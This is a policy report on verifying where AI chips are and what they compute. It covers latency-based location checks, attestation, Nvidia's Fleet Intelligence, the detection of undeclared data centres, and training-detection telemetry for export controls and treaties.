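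An owner can also deliberately slow the replies, but cannot make them arrive sooner than the distance allows. PLV can therefore prove that a chip is near a permitted place, but not that it is in a forbidden one. IAPS suggests a hard time limit. A chip passes if its reply arrives within the limit. Otherwise, the regulator treats its location as unconfirmed, even if the owner blames the network for the delay.

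A strict limit will fail many chips that are where their owners say they are. IAPS concluded from experiments with real ping times that the check might fail in more than half of cases to confirm that a chip was near a landmark if the calculation used the speed of light in a vacuum. More landmarks would help, as would placing them in data centres with direct connections to the internet providers that chip owners use.

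Calibration is another way to reduce these failures. Landmarks ping one another across known distances to measure how far a signal usually travels in a given time. The system then sets a distance limit that covers about 95% of those measurements. This gives a much smaller area than the light-speed limit, but someone with an unusually fast connection can be farther away than the calibrated limit allows.

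Suppose ordinary traffic around Kuala Lumpur covers only 100 km per millisecond. A smuggler in Hainan with a straight, private fibre line could answer in 19 milliseconds, and the calibrated system would place the chip within 950 km and clear it, even though it was in China. The light-speed limit would only place the chip within 2,850 km, so it would remain unconfirmed.

Renting such a line need not cost much. IAPS estimates that one strand of dark fibre (unused cable already in the ground) from Kaliningrad to Gdańsk would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month. IAPS also cites an experiment in which attackers moved a target's apparent position by up to 1,000 km by selectively adding delays, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Calibrated estimates are therefore useful for finding careless smugglers, but only the physical limit would be strong evidence against a government.

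### Making sure the right chip answers

Timing shows only how far away the signer is. To link the signature to a particular chip, PLV needs attestation. The chip computes a short digital summary of its firmware, the basic software that controls it, and uses its private key to sign the summary together with a fresh random number. The verifier uses the maker's certificate to check that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and compares the summary with the value the maker published for unaltered firmware.

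Nvidia already runs a remote attestation service. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that the service's result contains nothing about physical location. A chip in Shanghai could pass as easily as one in Kuala Lumpur. Attestation still helps PLV, because it provides a signature that a nearby device posing as the chip should not be able to produce.

A GPU usually cannot conduct this exchange alone, because the server's general-purpose processor (CPU) handles the network connection and relays the messages. The outline requires that the CPU be unable to copy the GPU's key or use it remotely. Otherwise, a CPU in Malaysia could answer for a GPU in China. The GPU's signing time also counts as travel time, and each additional millisecond adds 150 km to the maximum distance implied by the speed of light, so a practical system needs a fast signature.

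A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could defeat this check by having a small computer near the landmark answer promptly for the chip. If every chip has its own key, the smuggler must repeat the extraction for each one, which makes defeating the check expensive for a large shipment.

Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by measurable differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their method recognised previously seen chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. These tests cannot show that the method would work worldwide, where it would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips as they aged. Tamper-resistant packaging would instead protect the key itself (see the section on new chips).

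### How PLV compares with other methods

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compares the main ways of locating a chip on four criteria: verifiability (a regulator can confirm the result), accuracy (the location is precise enough), security (the method is reliable even when the owner is trying to cheat) and repeatability (the regulator can carry out the check again later). A co-author told Tavenner in an interview that only PLV and physical inspections meet all four. The other methods fail on security, and some also fail on verifiability or accuracy.

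| Method | Where the answer comes from | Main weakness | Meets all four of CSET's criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLV | Reply times measured by landmarks | Slow or absent replies settle nothing | Yes |
| Physical inspection | An inspector at the site | Costly to repeat at many sites | Yes |
| GPS | Satellite signals received at the chip | Cheap to fake, and weak indoors | No |
| Network address and similar methods | The networks to which the chip connects | Easy to disguise with a relay | No |
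| Inventory software | Reports from the owner's servers | Depends on equipment that the owner controls | No |
| Video inspection | Cameras on site or carried by staff | Staged or synthetic footage | No |
| Mail-in inspection | Selected chips sent to an official | Substituted or hurriedly retrieved chips | No |

GPS is the most precise of these methods, to about 3 metres in good conditions. But the receiver works out its position from radio signals, so false signals can mislead it. IAPS describes an attack that did this with about $200 worth of equipment, and University of Texas researchers used fake GPS signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting it. Metal and radio interference in data centres can also block the real signals. Authenticated signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo satellites, could help at sites near borders if owners installed outdoor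 antennas.

A network address shows where a connection appears to enter the internet. It can be wrong for innocent reasons, and anyone can change it by sending traffic through a virtual private network in another country. IAPS also cites an attack costing less than $120 that misled a method based on nearby networks. PLV uses the internet too, but sending traffic through another country slows the reply, so it cannot help a distant chip pass.

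Inventory software can list thousands of GPUs cheaply, but an owner who controls the server may be able to alter the software's reports, and any location the owner typed in is unverified.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, view video and mail-in checks more favourably than CSET does. They judge a method by whether it would make cheating more expensive, even if a determined smuggler could still evade it. For video, they suggest placing each camera in view of another, which would record any tampering. Where an operator will not install cameras, an inspector could direct the operator's staff through the building over a live video link and ask them to hold up a code or open a particular server. Staff could not predict these requests, so a video recorded in advance would be useless, though software that generates convincing video in real time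 might still fool the inspector.

A mail-in check requires the owner to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. An occasional request would add little work, because data centres already replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year. They rate the method's effectiveness as high, but the time limit seems to leave a smuggler enough time to fly the chip in, since a cargo flight from southern China to Malaysia takes a few hours. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established courier, which makes it harder to hide where the parcel came from. Officials would also have to recognise replicas and chips with altered serial numbers.

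### What it would cost

CSET concludes that location verification would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". IAPS's 2024 estimate was much lower, at probably less than $1 million to set up a software-only system and maintain it for several years. Most of the gap seems to come from what each estimate includes.

IAPS aimed only to confirm that chips were not in restricted countries. It expected to use features the chips already had, and left the exact placement of the landmarks for later work. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million, close to the earlier total, but add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark network, or $7.5 million to about $38 million over three years. CSET's preferred system also needs an independent operator, servers to collect the reports, and inspectors to investigate suspicious results.

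Even the higher figures are small compared with the value of the chips. The Chinese universities and institutes in C4ADS's records paid about $30,000 a chip, so $12.5 million would buy around 400. The network would cost at most $12.50 per chip each year if it served a million chips, or $125 if it served 100,000.

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling how much physical inspections and PLV would cost and how many diverted chips each could be expected to detect. Inspections were never better value than PLV, probably because a landmark can check another chip for almost nothing, while an inspector has to travel to each new site. CSET says PLV's advantage grows as companies install more chips.

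The result ranks two methods by value for money but does not estimate the share of smuggled chips that PLV would catch. The inputs matter because there is little public evidence on PLV outside simulations. Avellar and Grunewald report a successful prototype on H100s but describe it as rudimentary. CSET expects a working system to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but its researchers told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

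False alarms could take up much of the budget. If 1% of a million chips failed their checks, investigators would have 10,000 cases. But chips in one building share a network connection and will often fail together, so one visit might clear thousands of them. The cost therefore depends more on how many buildings contain chips that fail than on the number of those chips.

### Chips that do not answer

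A chip can answer only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald note that PLV therefore reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Landmarks could not have tracked the servers in the Super Micro case, which allegedly went on to China before they had ever run at their declared site. But if the register had recorded the date by which each chip should first report from its data centre, the missing replies would have drawn attention to the shipment.

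Smugglers could also disconnect a chip that was already in use, or block the landmark's messages. An innocent operator's chips could be unreachable too, since firewalls normally reject unexpected pings and a secure government site may have no internet connection. Chips also stop responding during repairs and after they fail.

The outline would require owners to report resales and retirements, so that a regulator could tell which chips had stopped responding for a known reason. Inspectors could then visit the last confirmed location of any other chip that stopped responding. If the chip was gone, they would know who had last been responsible for it, but not where it was. The regulator would have to set a deadline for restoring contact. A long deadline would give smugglers time to get away, while a short one would send inspectors to investigate ordinary network failures. On-chip licensing could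 make a chip stop working if it missed its checks, but that raises separate problems, which the section on new chips discusses.

A change in a chip's reply time can also be evidence that its owner has moved it, for example if its fastest reply has taken 6 milliseconds for months and then takes 30. IAPS warns that a change in the data centre's internet connection could have the same effect, so a sudden shift would justify only a closer look.

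PLV also requires trusting whoever runs the landmarks. An attacker who controls one can invent a fast reply without touching the chip or its key. IAPS cites research in which attackers who manipulated a third of the landmarks shifted an estimated location by about 700 km. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) proposes a method of combining measurements that tolerates a substantial share of dishonest participants. The method would give little protection if one organisation ran all the landmarks and was itself corrupted.

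Avellar and Grunewald would have chip makers set up the network, since chip makers control the firmware and know the hardware. CSET prefers an independent operator certified by BIS, because a chip maker would be checking its own customers. CSET also wants a single body to track each chip's intended location through every resale. At first, it would let companies choose any location verification method that meets the four criteria, and BIS could impose a common method after a trial period.

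Neither arrangement would satisfy China under a treaty. If a state controls a landmark, it can trust the maximum distance to the chip calculated from the speed of light, even if every other landmark gives false readings. But to confirm that a chip is in Beijing, the state needs a landmark nearby, where Chinese agents might tamper with it. Each government would therefore need protected equipment on the other's territory, perhaps in an embassy.

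The inspected state may also object to revealing exactly where its chips are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an alternative in which the chip measures its own distance from landmarks without revealing its identity to them. It could then report only that it was within an allowed area. This would keep its exact location private, but the verifier would have to trust the chip's calculation.

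Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking would need vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation, and that a chip's location means little unless we know who uses it. The point about users is sound, as Chinese companies' use of rented chips shows. The infrastructure argument is a weaker objection to using tracking for export controls, because the United States could begin with a few high-risk countries and rented servers. It is a stronger objection to using tracking for a treaty, because each side would have to allow the other's landmarks on its territory and explain every chip that didn't respond.

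### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The most widely deployed related system is Nvidia's optional software, announced in December 2025, which helps data-centre operators monitor the temperature, power use and faults of their GPUs. The customer installs an open-source program on each server, which sends readings to an online service run by Nvidia. The program can read the chip's condition but cannot change its settings. Nvidia also denied China's accusation that Nvidia GPUs contained hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

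Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing location verification based on communication delays with its own servers, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips. This is the principle behind PLV, with Nvidia operating the landmarks. Nvidia released the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for general use in May 2026. In a technical post that month, Nvidia describes attestation, inventory and health monitoring, and explains that its remote service checks each GPU's integrity against reference values.

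Nvidia's installation instructions for Fleet Intelligence limit attestation to Blackwell and newer GPUs. The software can also monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without attestation. For those chips, an auditor would have to rely more heavily on ordinary software readings from a server that the operator controls.

By early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly required cloud companies in South-East Asia to enrol in the tool if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that participation otherwise remained voluntary, and that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the tool.

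The requirement that Nvidia announced on 30 November extends to neoclouds outside the United States, though CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says it applies to "some" of them. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. At the time, Congress was preparing to question Nvidia's chief executive about how the company's chips had reached China, and was considering the Chip Security Act, which would legally require location verification.

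The tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, far more than a laboratory demonstration would involve, but that figure is not evidence that Nvidia has verified each GPU's location by signal timing or that the software has caught any smuggling. Nvidia did not say how many GPUs the new requirement would cover, as TradingCenter's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out, so outsiders cannot work out what share of them the tool already monitors.

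Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that, as of early December, Nvidia had also not given a starting date, said which generations of chips the requirement covers, or explained what would happen to a provider that refused. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia had not explained how it would verify locations during audits. If the tool relies on addresses that customers enter, it is inventory software with the weaknesses that CSET identified. If it times signed replies, its reliability will depend on the location of Nvidia's servers, the time limit for a reply, and what Nvidia does when a chip stops replying.

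## Finding undeclared data centres

AI chips that are missing from the register, or that no longer respond to a landmark server, still need a building, electricity and cooling. A state looking for them on a rival's territory would begin with national technical means, which are methods such as satellites and signals intelligence that don't require the rival to grant access. It could also use purchase records, bank transfers and information from people who work at the site.

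### What satellites show

Epoch AI's public database of AI data centres shows how much outsiders can learn about a large site that nobody is hiding. According to its *Methodology*, researchers usually start with a news report, company announcement or social media post and then look for the site in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and found freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there because Amazon had built similar ones in Indiana.

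A combination of three features distinguishes a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators beside it, and a substation connecting it to the grid. In China the substation is often inside a plain rectangular building, but the cables coming out of it are visible.

The cooling units also indicate how much power the computers use, because almost all of that power turns into heat. In sharp images, with pixels 30 cm across or smaller, analysts can count the fans and measure them. A statistical model based on hundreds of commercial products then gives the cooling capacity of each unit:

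computing power in megawatts = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But when analysts mistook one type of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

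Epoch AI says about 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If a site is estimated at 100 megawatts, the true figure would usually be between 71 and 140. Based on equipment specifications, errors could reach a factor of two, though Epoch AI has not seen any that large. Some of the sites used to check the model were also used to tune it, so errors could be larger at other sites.

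On 3 December 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's operating AI computing power, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. This is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites, mostly in the United States, and may never have looked for many of the others. It also acknowledges that it could miss many sites under 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard buildings are hard to identify because they have no obvious outside fans, yet they can house tens of thousands of chips.

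Finding data centres relies heavily on permits and press reports, and a secret site would generate neither. Satellite images could still reveal a new site during construction. Epoch AI reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images often enough to show land clearing and new roofs. An operator who moved chips into an existing factory would avoid this visible construction.

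### How small a site matters

At about 1.4 kilowatts for each installed H100, 100,000 chips need some 140 megawatts and 10,000 need 14. The smaller number can still train a capable model. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is half its 8-bit speed. If 10,000 of them sustained 40% of that for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they would perform:

10,000 × 990 trillion × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

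That is more than the estimated 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly double the total.

Whether such a site matters depends on what a treaty forbids. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100s within two years if the trend held. Ten thousand hidden chips could not match a run of that size, but they could break a treaty that banned all models above a fixed level of ability. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a fixed level about threefold a year. At that rate, matching GPT-4 three years later would take one twenty-seventh of the operations, which about 220 H100s could perform in 100 days while drawing 0.3 megawatts.

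Newer chips also need less power for the same work. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents and uses 237 megawatts for computing. Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028, which would cut the power per H100-equivalent from 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. At 0.44 kilowatts each, the 10,000 H100-equivalents in the example would need 4.4 megawatts instead of 14. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that efficiency had improved more slowly in the past, by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, the example's power needs would fall from 14 megawatts to about 8 over two years.

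Satellite detection seems to get much worse for sites below about 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the cooling equipment at sites of different sizes with that on ordinary buildings.

| Size in H100s | Power at 1.4 kilowatts each | Cooling equipment visible outside | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | Many large chillers or cooling towers | Large data centres without AI chips |
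| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | Rows of cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Mid-sized data centres without AI chips |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | A few air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.14 megawatts | Small condensers beside a 12-metre container | Ordinary air conditioning |

A site with 10,000 H100s can fit in about 2,000 square metres. A row of cooling towers beside a building that small would stand out, because small buildings rarely have them. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest.

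Koopmanschap and Barten also cite researcher Joshua Clymer's test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size. They caution that a single open study cannot establish the smallest detectable site, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But an owner trying to hide a site could make even a large one harder to recognise.

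Analysts who find a data centre must also work out whether it has AI chips, because most don't. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If analysts wrongly suspected 5% of 20,000 data centres without AI chips, inspectors would have to visit 1,000 sites unnecessarily.

### Electricity, heat and sound

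A busy AI cluster draws nearly the same power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Electricity records can reveal this pattern, but cryptocurrency mines, large refrigerated buildings and some factories also have steady loads. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. A site with 5,000 H100s would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, according to Scher and Thiergart.

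The monitoring state would also need the records, which usually belong to utilities on the suspected state's territory. Satellites can photograph a new power line but cannot measure how much electricity a site uses. A government could also avoid a new grid connection by taking over the supply of a closed factory or generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A 50-megawatt reactor could run about 35,000 H100s, not counting the power needed for cooling.

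Infrared images record heat instead of visible light. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to establish when a data centre has started operating, but drones need access to the airspace. Thermal images from the Landsat-8 satellite have a resolution of only 100 metres, and clouds often block the view. A sharper commercial satellite can distinguish areas 3.5 metres across, but many factories give off heat just as data centres do. Infrared is therefore better for checking a suspicious building than for finding one.

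Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined a more extreme way to hide heat: placing 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They put the power at 150 to 200 megawatts and calculated how fast the current would have to be to keep the water from warming by more than 0.3°C, which is within natural variation. For 200 megawatts of heat entering a layer of water 10 metres deep and 100 metres wide, the calculation is:

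200 million watts ÷ (4 million joules per cubic metre per degree × 0.3 degrees × 100 metres × 10 metres) ≈ 0.17 metres per second

Coastal currents are usually fast enough that a thermal satellite would probably not detect a data centre's waste heat. In a calm lake, the water could warm by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C if summer layering kept the heat near the surface.

Underwater microphones might work somewhat better, since transformers hum at a steady 100 or 120 hertz. Teague and colleagues estimate that a sensor would have to be within 5 to 20 km of the data centre, usually inside the suspected state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make similar sounds, so confirming the source would probably require sonar images of the seabed.

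The site would be easiest to find during construction. Only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a site needs. Satellites can follow those ships even if the crews switch off their tracking transponders. Repairs could expose the site later. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and common repairs involve unplugging or cleaning parts by hand.

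Teague and colleagues consider the seabed an unlikely place to hide a data centre. A mine is easier to maintain, and an ordinary industrial building is easier still, because deliveries and staff attract little attention. Both may be easier to find than a seabed site once they are running, but their construction is much less conspicuous.

An operator could hide chips inside a declared data centre, where power lines and cooling towers are expected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors look for hidden rooms by comparing the building with its design documents, a practice borrowed from nuclear inspections.

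### Purchases, money and insiders

Besides chips, a data centre needs transformers, generators, chillers and network switches. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes tracing this equipment through suppliers' public statements and confidential records. The best clue would be a combination of purchases that didn't fit the supposed buyer's business, such as a furniture factory ordering thousands of optical network connectors. However, most individual items have many ordinary uses, and customs records don't cover equipment that a state buys domestically. C4ADS used university contracts to show that Chinese procurement records can reveal purchases of restricted chips, but a secret project need not publish its contracts.

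Financial intelligence means tracing payments and the people behind them. In Epoch AI's cost model, a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including the chips and the building. At that rate, a 14-megawatt site would cost about $530 million and a 140-megawatt site $5.3 billion. A private company would struggle to hide half a billion dollars from its auditors, but a government can put the money in a secret military budget and pay domestic suppliers through its own banks. Tracing payments is therefore more useful against smugglers, who often need foreign banks and shell companies, than against governments.

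An insider can explain what a building is for, even if it is small or well disguised. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection among ways to verify AI developers' claims. Koopmanschap and Barten also include monitoring where AI researchers work. If several specialists left public jobs and stopped publishing, they might be working on a secret project, but they might equally have joined a lawful military programme or a private company.

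Insiders are less useful for finding smaller sites, because fewer people know about them. Many insiders would know only their own task. An electrician, for example, might believe that the machines were for weather forecasting. Informants can be mistaken or lie, so the monitoring body would need other evidence or an inspection before accusing anyone. It would also have to protect informants and perhaps their families, which is much harder when they live under the government they are exposing.

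### Spreading the computing over several sites

A state could split 100,000 H100s into twenty groups of 5,000, the group size that Scher and Thiergart warn about. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, each group would need 7 megawatts, which is below the size at which Clymer's software worked. Scher and Thiergart argue that a state determined to cheat could easily afford to split up its training, even if doing so made the training 30% more expensive.

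The sites would still have to exchange a lot of data. Usually, each site has a copy of the model and processes different training data. It calculates gradients, which indicate how to adjust the model's internal numbers, and the sites then average their gradients so that the copies stay the same. If they do this after every step, a slow connection leaves most of the chips idle.

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, and the gradient for each takes 16 bits. A full set of gradients is 1,600 gigabits, which takes 64 seconds to send over a connection of 25 gigabits per second. If each training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange gradients after every step, the chips spend about six-sevenths of their time waiting. If the sites instead train separately for 100 steps between exchanges, waiting adds only about 6% to the training time, but their copies of the model diverge between exchanges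 and the model may learn less well.

For commercial reasons, developers are improving methods for training a model across several sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts if growth continued, and suggests that companies may spread training across sites because so much power is hard to get in one place. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, reported that Google DeepMind had made such training 100 times more bandwidth-efficient. Google had already trained its Gemini models across several data centres, but over its own fast network. A government could lay or rent similar fibre between 20 sites, so bandwidth would probably not stop it from training a model across them.

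The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, studied a more extreme version with tens of thousands of tiny sites. Its proposed treaty would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and would count chips as one cluster if they were connected at more than 25 gigabits per second. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulates how a cheat could stay below both limits at each site and train a model over the internet.

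In response, MIRI added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory per unregistered cluster, the amount in 16 H100s. It found that this would nearly double the cost of cheating and that cheaters would need five times as many sites. The results are uncertain because the simulation extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

Spreading the chips across many sites defeats a search that relies on the size of each building, but it also gives the operator more places to keep secret. If each of 20 sites had an independent 10% chance of discovery in a year, the chance of at least one being found would be 88%. If the chance per site were only 2%, it would be 33%. No one has measured these rates, and the discoveries would not be fully independent, because the same cover story might protect every site and one supplier or technician might know about several. Finding one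 site would not necessarily reveal the others, because the operator could disguise the traffic between them.

### Estimates of what a state could hide

In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, the United States and China agree to locate all their AI chips and move them to data centres that the other side can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group expects the two governments to find 98.5% of existing chips, because giant data centres would be hard to hide and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would help to trace the rest. The group calculates that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

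Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, say about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. This figure is the share of chips that governments could account for, not the probability of finding a covert project, and it depends heavily on access to confidential records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had used public sources to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them, though knowing the owner does not always reveal the building. They think further work could reduce the number of unaccounted-for chips to about a million, which would set a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

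Commenters on *Additional research for Plan A* discussed a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before accounting for the chance of detection. Even at the 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent that Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, that many would need 660 megawatts. The operator would have to hide one enormous site or several smaller ones, such as 66 sites of 10 megawatts, each needing equipment and staff.

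Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious about smaller projects, concluding that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think sites at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide, though.

### Following chips or searching for buildings

Satellite evidence is weak for small sites, which supports Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking chips from the factory. A chip's register entry is equally useful whether the chip is in a giant campus or a small workshop. Over 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI in 2024, so searching for buildings would also send inspectors to many irrelevant sites, including some that run classified government networks.

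The argument is strong for new chips from plants that inspectors can watch, but much weaker for the old, smuggled and secretly made chips that a register could miss. Scher and Thiergart accept that a treaty would benefit from both approaches.

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors would need to search for hidden data centres only at the start of an agreement, provided they tracked every new chip afterwards. That condition is demanding, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They expect a secret factory for advanced chips to be easier to find than a secret data centre, and they consider building such a factory covertly infeasible today because of its size and complexity. Satellite surveillance could therefore help to protect the register even where it cannot find small clusters.

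## Checking what a data centre computes

Workload verification means checking what kind of computation a site performs. Knowing where the chips are does not show this, because an operator can use the same 10,000 H100s to answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next.

Training and inference both begin with a forward pass, in which the chips send text through the model layer by layer to get an output. Inference stops there, but in training the chips then compare the output with the correct answer, work back through the layers to find how each of the model's internal numbers should change (a backward pass), and update those numbers. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that a backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass. An operator training a model has to do this extra work, though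 they can disguise it.

Inspectors need different evidence for different rules. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, gives examples of rules that include reporting models during and after training, running only approved models, and keeping models from forbidden uses such as fraud. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors must estimate how many operations the training used. To enforce an approved list, they need evidence of which model produced an output. A ban on certain uses is the hardest to check because an approved model does much the same calculation whether it is writing a poem or a fraudulent email, so a person or a program has to examine the text. Cankaya therefore wants evidence detailed enough to identify every forward pass, though less detail could be enough for a treaty that only limited training.

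Under any rule, inspectors have to check that the declared work is genuine and that the chips did nothing else. The table lists the main methods, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Method | What it can show | What it exposes | Adding it to an existing site | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and customer records | What the operator says it ran, and for whom | Customers' names and use of computing | Operators already keep them | In everyday use, but easy to falsify |
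| Power readings and chip telemetry | Whether a chip is probably training | Timing of the work, and perhaps the model's structure | Software, or a sensor on each power cable | Measured on one to eight GPUs |
| Network taps | Whether the operator has kept a true record of the traffic | Very little, if inspectors receive only fingerprints of the data | Fairly easy at the boundary, hard inside racks | Components on sale; cost and performance estimated on paper |
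| Protected computing environments | Which code a chip has loaded | The identity of the code | Only on chips that support them | On sale for single machines; whole sites on paper |
| Recomputation | Whether a sample of the records is true | A verdict, if the equipment works | Needs taps and a guarded room | Prototypes of some parts; whole system on paper |

### Logs and customer records

A data centre's scheduling software records which job ran on which chips and for how long, and its bills show who paid. Inspectors could add up the recorded chip-hours and compare the total with the number of chips in the register. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and the records account for 7 million. If the chips sustain 40% of their 16-bit speed, the unexplained 200,000 chip-hours could provide:

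200,000 × 3,600 seconds × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations

That is about 1.4% of GPT-4's estimated total, so a gap of this size could not hide a comparable run in a single month.

The calculation assumes that the other 7 million chip-hours were used as recorded. A dishonest operator could label a month of training as customer service, so it is unlikely to leave a gap in the records. Even accurate records are sensitive, because a competitor could infer from the size and dates of a customer's jobs that a new model is coming.

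Records are better evidence when someone other than the suspected company keeps them. Some governance proposals would have cloud companies keep records on their customers and report large training runs. From October 2023 to January 2025, an American executive order required developers to report runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer could try to stay below such a threshold by splitting a run among several cloud companies, each of which would see only a smaller job. Rahman and Tajdari note that detecting a split run depends on each company being able to recognise training on its own machines, however the customer describes it.

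### Power readings and chip telemetry

Nvidia GPUs constantly measure their power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed, among other things. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. They used the readings to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to tell training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time. Collecting the readings did not measurably slow the chips. A more detailed profiling tool that other researchers tried made the work take 13 to 54 times as long.

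The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. At a site with 10,000 chips serving customers, that would mean about 300 false alarms each time inspectors checked every chip. The classifier was also less accurate on unfamiliar hardware. When trained on one type of data-centre chip, it was over 90% accurate on another, but when trained on consumer chips, it often misclassified more than half of the runs on data-centre chips.

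Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds trying to defeat their own classifier with 20 kinds of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or adding idle time. They tested each disguise on a classifier that had not been trained on it, to imitate an operator who invents a new one. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but it fell below 90% for five of the disguises and to 43% for the hardest. Inspectors would not necessarily be more likely to catch a run because it lasts for weeks, since a disguise that works once may keep working.

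The largest of these tests used eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari's main categories of training also leave out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. This kind of training could be harder to recognise because the chips spend much of their time generating answers, which looks like inference.

As with inventory software, an owner who controls the server can falsify the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the H100 has no tamper-proof log of its use. Telemetry could still help a cloud company check its customers today, because customers do not control the underlying machine. Inspectors would need protected counters to check the machine's owner (see the section on new chips).

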